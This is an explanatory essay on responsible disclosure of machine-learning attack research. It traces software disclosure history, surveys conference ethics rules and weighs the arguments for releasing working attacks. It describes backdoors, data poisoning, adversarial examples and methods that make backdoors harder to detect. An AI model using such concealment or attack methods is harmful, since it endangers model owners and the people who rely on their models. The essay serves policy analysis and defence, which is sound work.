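# Responsible disclosure of attack research in machine learning

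## Attack papers and the ways to disclose a flaw

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A branch of computer science studies how an adversary can deliberately make them fail. Its typical product is the attack paper, whose main result is a method for making a machine-learning system fail, leak information or misbehave. Whoever has such a result must decide how much of it to publish, when, and whom to tell first. "Responsible disclosure" is one way of deciding, and it comes from computer security, where it emerged after a long quarrel between the people who found flaws in software and the companies that sold it.

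An attack paper explains an idea for an attack and reports how often it succeeded. A working attack is everything someone else would need to carry it out, such as code, prompts, poisoned data and settings. Authors can release both or only the paper, and much of the disagreement over disclosure is about whether to release the working attack.

### The main kinds of attack

Adversarial examples are ordinary-looking inputs crafted to make a model give wrong answers. Han and Rubinstein (2017) noted in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* that such inputs easily fool a wide range of models, from neural networks to simple decision trees.

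In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a model by planting chosen examples in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper on an older type of classifier, describes an attacker who looks for the single extra example that will most reduce the model's accuracy.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. One way to plant it is to poison the training data.

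Other attacks extract information from a model. Model stealing copies a model that its owner meant to keep private, and training-data extraction recovers pieces of a model's training data, which may include personal information. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards should block.

Backdoors show why stealth matters to the decision to publish. Stealth is the degree to which an attack escapes notice by people, tests or detection tools. Suppose a toy classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gets 970 of its owner's 1,000 test photographs right. Someone then plants a backdoor that makes it label any photograph with a small yellow square in the corner as "dog". None of the test photographs has a yellow square, so the backdoored classifier can still score 970, the same as a sound one. Testing on 100,000 photographs without yellow squares would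 not help either.

A cruder attack that cut a model's accuracy from 97% to 80% would show up in an accuracy test, and the owner would look for the cause. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged gives the owner no reason to look. A paper about such a backdoor may be the only way owners learn that they should check for one, but it may also spread a method whose victims will not notice it.

### How computer security reached its compromise

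Software vendors and the people who find flaws in their products argued about how to disclose those flaws before machine learning researchers did. A finder's simplest option is silence. *Disclosure Choices*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the reasons for it. Some finders hope that attackers will never discover a flaw nobody mentions, and some vendors want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. It is hard to tell whether silence works, because the flaws are by definition not public. A vendor can also keep a flaw partly secret by telling only its customers, but this is seldom practical for software that anyone can install.

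CERT/CC began work in November 1988, at the direction of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm had infected computers across the early internet. It became the standard go-between. Paul Vixie (1994), a programmer whose own software had been the subject of a recent CERT warning, described the usual process in a mailing-list post. Someone notices attackers using a hole and tells CERT, which tells the vendors. Some vendors write a patch (a corrective update) and others ignore the report. CERT then announces that the hole exists, with pointers to the patches but without the details. Vixie would have liked the details sooner, but he judged CERT's practice close to the least bad one available because there was no way to inform only the well-meaning.

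Many on the same list, Bugtraq, disagreed. Scott Chasin had founded it in November 1993 as a public place to share flaws. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridgement of their 2022 history of the period, the list was attractive because it had no moderator at first, so no intermediary could remove information and issue a vague advisory. Bugtraq became a centre of the movement for full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw and its working attack at once, without waiting for a fix. Supporters argued that the underground often knew these attacks already and that system administrators needed the details to check their own machines. Opponents replied that full disclosure armed attackers and that the pressure it put on vendors amounted to extortion.

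Researchers who found flaws complained that vendors did nothing until someone embarrassed them. The security writer Bruce Schneier gives the classic account in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). A flaw mostly hurts a product's users and costs its maker little, so the maker has little incentive to pay for repairs. Companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, and sometimes threatened to sue them. If researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". In Schneier's telling, companies fixed the flaws only after researchers published the full details.

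That history comes from an advocate, but less partisan sources lend it some support. CERT/CC (2000), which refused to distribute working attacks, observed that people who found flaws and had no responsible channel for reporting them often felt they had to go public to coerce vendors. Goerzen and Coleman recount a case from 1997, when the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exploited weak password protection in Windows NT. Most of the security community thought the tool exposed a flaw, but Microsoft denied that there was one. Some researchers came to see embarrassing vendors as the whole point of going public. Bernstein (2001) wrote that immediate disclosure without warning "punishes the programmer for his bad code", in reply to someone who had called it "self-evidently foolish".

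Vendors had a grievance too, and they could support it with the worms that spread through computer networks around the world in 2001, including Code Red and Nimda. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, blamed what he called information anarchy. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that every one of these worms exploited a flaw for which step-by-step instructions had already been published, and that some even reused the published code and file names. This is strong evidence that the worms' writers copied, but it doesn't show what they could have done without help. Culp also conceded that patches had been available beforehand, some for as much as a year, and that few people had installed them. He wanted finders to work privately with the vendor until a patch was ready, then publish what the flaw affected and how to guard against it, without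 instructions for exploiting it.

By then, a set of guidelines known as RFPolicy had already outlined a compromise. As CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* describes it, the policy told researchers to contact the vendor privately and allow time for a fix, after which they were free to publish everything. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and then publishes after an agreed time. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo. It gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, and the vendor has a reason to use that time because the finder can still publish. Schneier approved of the arrangement but insisted that it worked only as long as full disclosure remained a threat.

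Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure", and many people still use that name. Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), hoping to get past the long-running debate between the two camps. Under Microsoft's definition, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator who passes the report on. The vendor then gets a chance to offer a tested fix before the details become public, though Microsoft set no deadline.

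Starting in October 2000, CERT/CC's policy was to publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It left working attacks out of its announcements because, in its experience, few people could benefit from them compared with the number their misuse would harm. CERT/CC could publish sooner if there were signs that attackers were already using a flaw, or later if fixing it required changing a technical standard.

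CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still keeps the 45 days and describes the coordinator's role more fully. The coordinator forwards the report to the vendors, negotiates dates with them, and publishes their statements, even those that dispute its assessment. It also shares the information early with trusted parties who can help, often including vendors whose products do not have the flaw. It may decline a case, depending on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether it has anything to add. A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects many companies at once or when there is no company left to tell. For readers who work on language models, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) write in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that a finder with nobody to coordinate with may report only to an emergency response team like CERT/CC, or to a trusted community, if publication would probably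 lead to abuse.

How long an embargo should last has never been settled, and the debate resumed in late 2026. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had given vendors 90 days to write a patch and users up to 30 more to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a flat 90 days from 13 November, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The change was a response to language models, which help attackers find flaws faster, make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw, and can work out an attack from a patch almost as soon as the patch appears. Three days later, the AI company Anthropic announced shorter embargoes for flaws it reports to others. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting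 in January 2027.

Some doubt that vendors can keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Project Zero's vendors had raised a related worry that some of them would stop trying if they knew they could not meet a deadline. Silvanovich gives this as one reason for shortening the period in steps.

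### Where a flaw in a model can differ

All of these rules were developed for software bugs. They assume that a particular company is responsible for the flaw, can write a fix and can get it to users. That is reasonable for a typical bug, which is a programmer's mistake that a small change to the code corrects. Each of these assumptions can be false for a flaw in a model.

A flaw may belong to a whole class of models. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note on adversarial examples in the format it uses for software bugs. According to the note, the flaw lay in gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a model little by little to reduce its errors. Any classifier trained this way was open to manipulation. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note concerned no particular product. It also knew of no specific practical solution. In a passage added to the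 web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC discusses whom it could have told. The inventors of gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix systems already in use. The developers of the affected products could perhaps act, but nobody has a list of them, and it is often impossible to tell from the outside whether a product contains such a model.

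Even when someone is clearly responsible for a flaw, fixing it may require retraining the model. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to rewrite. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, its large language model. Correcting the data and retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, and OpenAI decided the bug was not worth the expense. Retraining may also fail to fix a flaw fully. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62% and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time.

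It can even be unclear when a model has a flaw to report. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, and a single wrong answer does not meet it. Vendors differ widely in whether they acknowledge AI-specific flaws at all, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download and run. It can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies that other people already hold or the variants they have built from them. Old software has a milder form of this problem. Lohn and Hoffman recall that the WannaCry attack of 2017 hit Britain's National Health Service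 hard because the service still relied on Windows XP. But software vendors often have a channel for sending out updates, and a downloaded file of weights has none. A flaw in an open-weight model is therefore hard to call patchable, if that means the developer can stop the attack from working for everyone affected.

Researchers have reached four conclusions about what someone who finds an attack should do. Some think authors should publish the working attack with the paper. Others think authors should first warn those the attack affects, then publish after an embargo. A third group thinks authors should publish the finding but withhold the parts that make the attack work. The most restrictive view is that researchers should not write some attack papers at all.

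## What conferences ask authors of attack papers

Whichever of these views authors hold, they usually want a conference to accept their paper. Researchers in machine learning and computer security publish mainly at large annual conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge each submission. A conference that attaches ethical conditions to acceptance therefore has some influence over what authors disclose and when. These conditions vary considerably between conferences.

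### NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, first required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society, good and bad. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that authors attach to the paper. In its current handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) requires no separate section on impact but still asks authors to consider what harm their work might do. They can discuss it anywhere in the paper, but they get no extra pages for it.

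Authors must also follow the conference's Code of Ethics, and several of its clauses bear on attack papers. Under the security clause, researchers should consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents and, if so, take concrete steps to recommend or build protections. The safety clause covers foreseeable ways a technology could injure or kill people, including through misuse. Under another clause, authors should state whether their approach could help someone commit fraud, harass people or impersonate public figures. Anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access.

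Most of this is advice, and authors judge for themselves how it applies. NeurIPS uses firmer language in only a few places. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, that prohibition could cover much attack research, since attacking someone else's system is often a crime. NeurIPS has published attack papers for years, so its organisers evidently interpret the clause more narrowly, but they don't explain how narrowly.

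The Code's only sentence on disclosure says that authors who expose a security vulnerability in a system should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system's owners. For a flaw in a company's chatbot, this means finding out how the company wants to receive reports and doing as it asks. NeurIPS sets no deadline and gives no advice for cases where the owner has no procedure or insists on silence. The rule is also hard to apply to an attack on a whole class of models, because there may be no specific owner to notify, as with CERT/CC's note on gradient descent.

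NeurIPS can investigate a suspected breach of the Code at any time, even after the conference. It may reject the paper or revoke its publication, remove the authors from the reviewing system, and give their names to sister conferences. It may also inform their universities or employers and impose sanctions at future NeurIPS conferences.

On the checklist, authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. A "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about the harm their work could do. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in a publicly shared image model until someone retrains the model for their own purpose. The paper includes the completed checklist, with the conference's guidance under each question, as a recent example of how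 attack researchers can answer.

One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. According to the guidance, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use but need not speculate about remote ones. For example, someone who improves an image generator should mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a better general method for training neural networks need not. Authors who identify a harm could also discuss ways to reduce it, such as gated release (giving access only to approved users), monitoring for misuse, and "providing defenses in addition to attacks".

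Jin and colleagues answer yes and justify this in one sentence, which refers readers to the introduction, the description of the attacker and the experiments. The experiments include tests of seven existing defences. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or removed it only by making the model much less useful. The seventh, built for one family of models, detected and repaired the backdoor in that family. This result is useful to owners of those models. Owners of other models learn that they have no dependable defence yet, and attackers who read the paper learn this too.

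A separate question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Jin and colleagues answer that they release no backdoored models, only the code needed to reproduce their results. Elsewhere on the checklist they say this code is public, with commands for running it, under the MIT License, which puts almost no limits on its use. Withholding the models has some value, because nobody can download one by mistake or pass it off as sound, but anyone with suitable hardware can use the code to make a backdoored model. The answer still fits the question, because NeurIPS asks there about data and models and does not mention code, which in this case is most of the working attack.

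### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

Other machine learning conferences have set different requirements. ICML's 2025 instructions required an impact statement in every paper, much as NeurIPS had in 2020, and supplied a stock sentence for authors who thought no particular consequence needed highlighting. ICLR's 2025 rules bound authors to a code of ethics and encouraged them to add an ethics statement, but did not require one.

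In 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, had the requirements closest to those of NeurIPS. Its authors completed a checklist that included a question on whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, and a separate ethics section was optional. Authors at NeurIPS and the ACL conferences therefore had to answer specific questions, whereas an ICML author could comply with one borrowed sentence.

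### The security conferences in 2026

Security conferences have more detailed rules on disclosure, because their authors regularly find flaws in products that people are using. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares that year's rules at six of them: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, EuroS&P, CCS, NDSS and AsiaCCS. All six reserve the right to reject a paper whose authors have not dealt adequately with ethics, but they agree on little else.

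| Conference | Ethics section | Weighing benefits against harms | Telling the owner about a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Every paper | Required | Before submission, unless authors justify a delay |
| IEEE S&P | Every paper, though it may read "None" | Where relevant | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| EuroS&P | Not required | Required | No specific rule |
| CCS | Papers that raise ethical concerns | In those papers | In those papers, following USENIX Security's policy |
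| NDSS | Optional | Required | Authors report a serious flaw or discuss their plan to |
| AsiaCCS | Not required | No specific rule | No specific rule |

USENIX Security had the most demanding rules. Every paper needed an appendix of up to a page in which the authors considered everyone their research might affect, including companies, users and the research team. They had to assess the effects of doing the research and, separately, of publishing it. They also had to describe which harms they had reduced and which remained, and explain why they had gone ahead. The conference warned authors against deciding first and looking for arguments afterwards, and against assuming that whatever earlier researchers did is still acceptable. It said the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. The separate assessment of publishing reflects a worry that a paper can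 help malicious actors by disclosing tools and methods, even if the experiments harmed nobody. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) describes the same worry.

USENIX Security wanted authors to report a flaw to the responsible party as soon as they found it. Waiting is risky, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and a fix takes time to develop. Authors who had not reported the flaw before submitting needed convincing reasons why the delay was better for the people at risk, or the conference could reject the paper. For a flaw that affected many organisations, the conference suggested reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Authors could also ask the conference to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opened on 12 August 2026. For first-round papers, whose final versions were due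 in mid-January, this could extend an embargo by almost seven months.

IEEE S&P allowed more time. Its call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, strongly recommended that authors report flaws before submitting, but required it only by the deadline for replying to reviewers, roughly three months later. The organisers would consider a longer delay only in exceptional situations, and reviewers could count an unreported flaw against a paper. The rule applied to vulnerabilities in deployed systems, so it arguably doesn't cover a new way of planting backdoors that researchers have tried only on their own copies of models.

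The other conferences asked for less. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* required an ethics section only where a paper raised concerns, for instance by analysing real-world vulnerabilities, and it referred authors to USENIX Security's policy for details. NDSS made the section optional but expected authors to anticipate and address the harm that publishing their work might do. It could reject a paper that failed to do so "regardless of scientific merit". EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devoted only a sentence or two to ethics, which Happe and Cito think leaves authors unsure what to write. AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 is more specific and asks for an ethics appendix whenever a submission may raise concerns.

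USENIX Security, by contrast, made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, and the change surprised many authors. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that the conference rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed feared that heavy regulation would lead authors to merely comply and leave their ethics sections to language models.

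For 2027, USENIX Security "strongly" encourages the appendix but does not require it. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and they want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

### The Menlo Report

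Four of the six conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. CCS does so indirectly, through another conference's policy. The report grew out of a controversy among network researchers about botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals have taken over and control remotely. Researchers disagreed, for example, about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate a botnet to study it.

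The Menlo Report has four principles, three of which come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethics for research on people. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which normally requires their informed consent. Beneficence means maximizing the probable benefits of research and minimizing the probable harms. Justice means distributing the benefits and burdens fairly among different groups. The fourth, respect for law and public interest, covers obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

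Suppose researchers discover a way to plant a backdoor in a model that thousands of companies have downloaded. To apply the principle of beneficence, they would weigh how much a paper would help those companies against how much it would help attackers. Justice complicates this because large companies with security teams may get most of the benefit while small ones bear most of the risk. Respect for persons is hard to apply because the researchers cannot ask everyone who would be exposed. The fourth principle includes openness about methods, which favours publishing.

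Authors can apply all four of the Menlo Report's principles carefully and still find that they conflict. USENIX Security acknowledged this in 2026 and asked authors who face such a conflict to explain how and why they made their decision. A harder problem is that beneficence depends on whether published attacks help defenders more than attackers. Authors who disagree on this factual question can follow the report equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same attack.

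Security conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS) and found that the first to mention the report was IEEE S&P's in 2022, ten years after the report appeared. Their interviewees considered it not very "actionable" and too focused on the problems of its time.

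### Enough detail to reproduce, not enough to misuse

Conferences also want other researchers to be able to check results. USENIX Security introduced new ethics guidelines and a policy on sharing code and data in the same *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024). The two are compatible for most papers but often conflict for attack papers, because the material researchers need to confirm that an attack works may also allow others to carry it out.

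NeurIPS requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. It tells reviewers that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to do this. It also asks authors about reproducibility in its checklist and warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably. The rules for code are looser. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because its authors withheld the code, unless the code is central to the contribution, and a detailed description can be enough.

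An author can therefore withhold the code for an attack but not the explanation of how the attack works. The protection this gives depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild from the description. Withholding the code may deter casual attackers and give defenders some time if a competent programmer would need a month to rebuild the attack, but if an afternoon is enough, it does little except inconvenience other researchers.

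USENIX Security's 2026 rules instead required authors to share their code, data and other research materials when they submitted, and to keep them public after acceptance. Under the conference's *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share them meant immediate rejection, even for a conditionally accepted paper. But authors could hold material back to stop attackers from using a method before defences were in place, provided they gave their reasons in a compulsory appendix on open science.

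ACM CCS made a similar exception when releasing an attack too early would put deployed systems at risk. It encouraged authors in these cases to supply a partial or redacted version. A paper could still fail if a central claim depended on missing material and the reviewers found the justification unconvincing.

Both conferences framed these exceptions around the timing of release. That suits a flaw that can be patched, since authors can release everything once the fix is out. But if the flaw is in an open-weight model, some people may never have a defence. Neither conference specifies whether authors may then withhold the code permanently, so that depends on whether they can convince reviewers.

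USENIX Security's 2027 rules ease the conflict somewhat. Under these rules, authors should give reviewers the materials in confidence wherever possible and mark the parts they will not make public. Reviewers can then check the evidence for an attack without making public the means to carry it out. Later researchers still cannot repeat the experiment from the original materials and must trust that the reviewers checked carefully.

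The same rules also require more explanation for withholding code than for publishing it. An author who withholds code must justify this in the open science appendix, which is still compulsory. The ethics appendix is now voluntary, so an author who releases a complete working attack has to defend that choice in writing only if the reviewers ask. This arrangement makes sense for most research, where openness is usually harmless. For a stealthy backdoor, authors should arguably have to justify releasing the code rather than withholding it.

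### What happens to a flagged paper

At NeurIPS, a reviewer who suspects a serious ethical problem can flag the paper under categories that include "safety and security". Ethics reviewers then write comments, which the authors can see and answer. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, take these comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject it on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit.

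Reviewers can raise some problems directly with the area chair, without an ethics review. NeurIPS gives the example of authors who fail to discuss how their method could be used for harm as well as for defence (its dual-use implications). The authors may then have to revise the paper, or may receive a rejection with encouragement to submit elsewhere, as they would for any other correctable fault. Failing to discuss misuse in an attack paper is therefore risky, but this process does not require authors who discuss it frankly to withhold anything.

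The leading security conferences began setting up research ethics committees in 2022. Many of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed linked this to a paper IEEE S&P had accepted in 2021. For that paper, University of Minnesota researchers had submitted flawed code to the open-source Linux project without asking permission, to see whether the maintainers would notice. USENIX Security's first committee consisted of 15 experienced reviewers from different fields.

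Such a committee usually works on papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged. One or two members read the paper and use the submission system to ask the authors about anything unclear. They then make a recommendation, but the program chairs decide. The chairs occasionally publish a contested paper with a statement on ethics attached. CCS has no central committee and leaves these cases to the chairs of its subject tracks.

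Ethics reviewers thus have influence but no veto, and they usually see a paper only after the authors have finished the research, and may already have published it elsewhere. NeurIPS accepts papers that have appeared as preprints. USENIX Security lets authors post a preprint, or even disclose a vulnerability to the public, during review. Rejecting such a paper does not take the attack out of circulation. Hantke and colleagues point to two proposals for getting ethical advice to researchers sooner. One would have them register a study before they begin it, as medical researchers do, and the other would create federated review boards to examine plans early.

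## The case for publishing the working attack

USENIX Security and ACM CCS treat releasing code as the norm and require authors to justify withholding it. Many attack researchers likewise want to release their own papers, code and data together, because they think secrecy does little to protect people and makes defenders' work much harder. Most of their arguments come from cryptography and computer security, but one applies mainly to backdoors and other attacks that victims cannot see.

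### Secrecy as a defence

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can change. An army must expect the enemy to learn the design eventually by capturing soldiers and equipment. The army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole cipher system may take years. Security researchers apply the principle more broadly and distrust any system whose safety depends on outsiders not knowing how it works.

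Lent and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They write that the security community has largely rejected "security through obscurity" because it is difficult to maintain, "creates a false sense of security" and conflicts with scientific openness. Machine learning researchers often build Kerckhoffs's assumption into their tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples. The designers of all thirteen claimed their defence would hold against an attacker who knew the model's structure and weights.

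Kerckhoffs's principle supports publication less than it first appears to. Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, which is different from advising anyone to tell the enemy. His reasoning also depends on having a key that can be changed. A model with a known weakness usually has no equivalent, and its owner may have to retrain it at great cost. Secrecy can therefore be the only defence available for a while, even if it is a poor one. The principle does support warning owners not to count on an attack staying unknown just because nobody has published it.

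Supporters of publication add that the most dangerous attackers don't need the paper. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with already well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Someone with similar training and worse motives could have done the same. Researchers have also found the same attack independently, as with a model-stealing attack on commercial language models.

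This argument is convincing when applied to skilled attackers, but weaker for people who copy attacks, as the 2001 worm writers did. Such people may not try at all without a complete working attack.

### Defenders' time

If a paper describes an attack without providing the code, attackers and defenders both have to rebuild it. Lent and colleagues expect attackers to finish first, and worry that they can take advantage of the time defenders spend rebuilding the attack. Criminals and governments have strong incentives to turn a weakness into something usable, while defenders also have to sort through alerts, respond to incidents and maintain their systems. In a sample of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, Lent and colleagues found that 36% effectively provided no code. Some of these papers linked to an empty repository or a dead page.

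Advocates of publishing working attacks cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Because this figure measures attackers' speed after disclosure, it supports waiting for a fix as much as it supports giving defenders the code.

The argument also assumes that defenders can use the code once they have it. A security team at a company that trains models can run it against its own systems the same afternoon, but a hospital that bought a finished model probably has to wait for its supplier. If language models can work out an attack from a software patch, as Google's Project Zero says they can, they can presumably rebuild many attacks from a paper. Withholding code would then delay both defenders and attackers less than it used to.

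### Testing a defence

The argument from testing has the best evidence behind it. A designer has to attack a defence to find out whether it works, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. In machine learning, the relevant test is an adaptive attack, which is built to get around a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no designers tested their defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still got around all thirteen defences in their study, although all had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and almost all had been tested with an adaptive attack.

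Some of the differences were large enough that anyone relying on the published figures would have thought the systems much safer than they were. One defence, which detects manipulated images, handled 30% of them correctly under its designers' own attack but 11% under a better one. For a related classifier, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%.

One of the thirteen cases is a good argument for releasing code as well as a description. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that a defence's test results looked odd, and read its code to find out why. The designers had tested it with a version of a standard attack that left out a usual step. They later said the omission was deliberate, but their paper did not mention it, so people who read only the paper could not have seen the problem. With a better attack, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to zero on a standard set of small images.

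Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks, but urged other researchers not to use the attacks as templates. Their reason was an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak. A designer who tests only against published attacks will therefore learn little about how strong the defence is. Tramèr and colleagues thought earlier papers had contributed to the problem by presenting only the final, successful attack, so they also described their reasoning and failed attempts.

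Defence designers need to learn how to construct attacks, and a careful explanation may help them more than a finished program. The program is still useful for checking the original claim and for showing quickly that a defence fails. These uses require that researchers who test defences can get the code, but do not by themselves require public release.

### When the victim cannot notice

Supporters of publication also argue that a paper may be the only warning victims of a backdoor get, because the backdoor gives them no reason to look for it.

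Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of model, even if the attacker has not seen the rest of the training data. For linear models, which add up weighted features of the input, they also prove that under certain conditions the backdoored model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one on all ordinary inputs. They found no difference on 100 random test examples. To find such a backdoor, an owner would have to look beyond the model's answers to ordinary inputs, for instance at the training data.

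Victims cannot notice a backdoor, which is a strong reason to announce that the attack exists. This is a weaker reason to release the working attack, since an announcement alone can prompt owners to check their models. The code helps later, when someone builds a detector and needs to test it against the real attack. A warning is most useful when owners can act on it. Theorists have described backdoors that no practical test could find, and owners can do little about those except choose their suppliers more carefully.

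Critics object that a paper on a stealthy attack also teaches concealment, and the history of backdoor research gives them some support. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early backdoors used visible patches as triggers. Researchers then designed triggers that were nearly invisible. Defenders found that triggered images often still formed a separate cluster in the model's internal representation, and researchers responded with attacks that blurred the clusters. When defenders began searching the weights for unusually sensitive parts, researchers built an attack called Grond that spreads its influence more evenly.

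In this history, papers on detection guided the next attack as much as papers on attacks did. Lent and colleagues found one defence paper whose authors admitted that criminals might study the defence to get around it. A policy of keeping concealment methods secret would therefore have to cover many defence papers too, which few people want.

Tajalli and colleagues also offer evidence that backdoor attacks are harder to conceal than individual papers suggest. They measured the traces that ten attacks on image classifiers leave in the altered image, in the model's internal representation of it, and in the weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three places. Grond was the best balanced, but in the place where it did worst it still ranked around the 42nd percentile, with zero being the smallest trace. Attacks that left small traces in the internal representation and the weights also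 tended to succeed less often. Researchers who call their attack stealthy have often checked only one of these places, and defenders can look in the others.

In their ethics appendix, Tajalli and colleagues call backdoor research "inherently dual-use". They argue that their study is safe because it introduces no new attack, makes no existing attack more effective and offers no new way to evade detection. They release their code, backdoored models and poisoned data. Their argument is reasonable for a study that only measures, but it doesn't apply to a paper that contributes a better-hidden backdoor. Two of the researchers had helped write such a paper, which introduced Grond, a year earlier.

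The measurements are also of limited help to victims, because all but one require clean data together with either the trigger or the poisoned examples, which someone who merely suspects a backdoor doesn't have. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that attackers could tune a backdoor to score well on any fixed set of measurements. Their evidence does show that published stealth methods do not yet hide a backdoor from all the measurements at once.

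### How two papers justify release

Authors who accept these arguments should use their impact statements to apply them to the specific attack. The statement by Tramèr and colleagues is fairly specific. They told the researchers behind all thirteen defences about the attacks before making the paper public, and offered to share the manipulated images. The researchers behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed that the results were accurate. Tramèr and colleagues called this responsible disclosure, although its main effect was to check the findings, since they did not believe any system in use relied on these defences.

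They then acknowledged that someone might still use their methods to break a system in use now or later. They called this unavoidable, and said the help to designers of new defences "significantly outweighs" the help to a malicious actor.

This counts as weighing harm, at least in part. Readers learn who might suffer and why the immediate danger is small, and they could disprove the claim about systems in use by finding a counterexample. The final comparison is mostly assertion. Tramèr and colleagues support it by saying that their paper is about evaluating defences, not attacking real systems, but an attacker can use the paper regardless of its purpose.

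Peinemann and colleagues say much less. They explain in an appendix that their experiments involved no people or live systems and used only public data, which addresses harm from doing the research. They acknowledge "potential misuse risks" from publishing it without naming any, and write that these are "far outweighed" by the advantages of making such attacks public and letting others develop defences. They also appeal to a long tradition of attack research, and release all of their code and data.

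The authors only assert that publication is justified, though a reader can put together a decent defence of it from the rest of the paper. In the conclusion, they say that one-poison attacks deserve further study because of their "extreme economic value for attackers". An ethics appendix should discuss that sort of harm, and theirs doesn't mention it. Other facts lower the value of the release to an attacker: the results concern simple models, the code reproduces experiments on standard datasets, and the authors did not try to hide the poisoned example from tools that screen training data.

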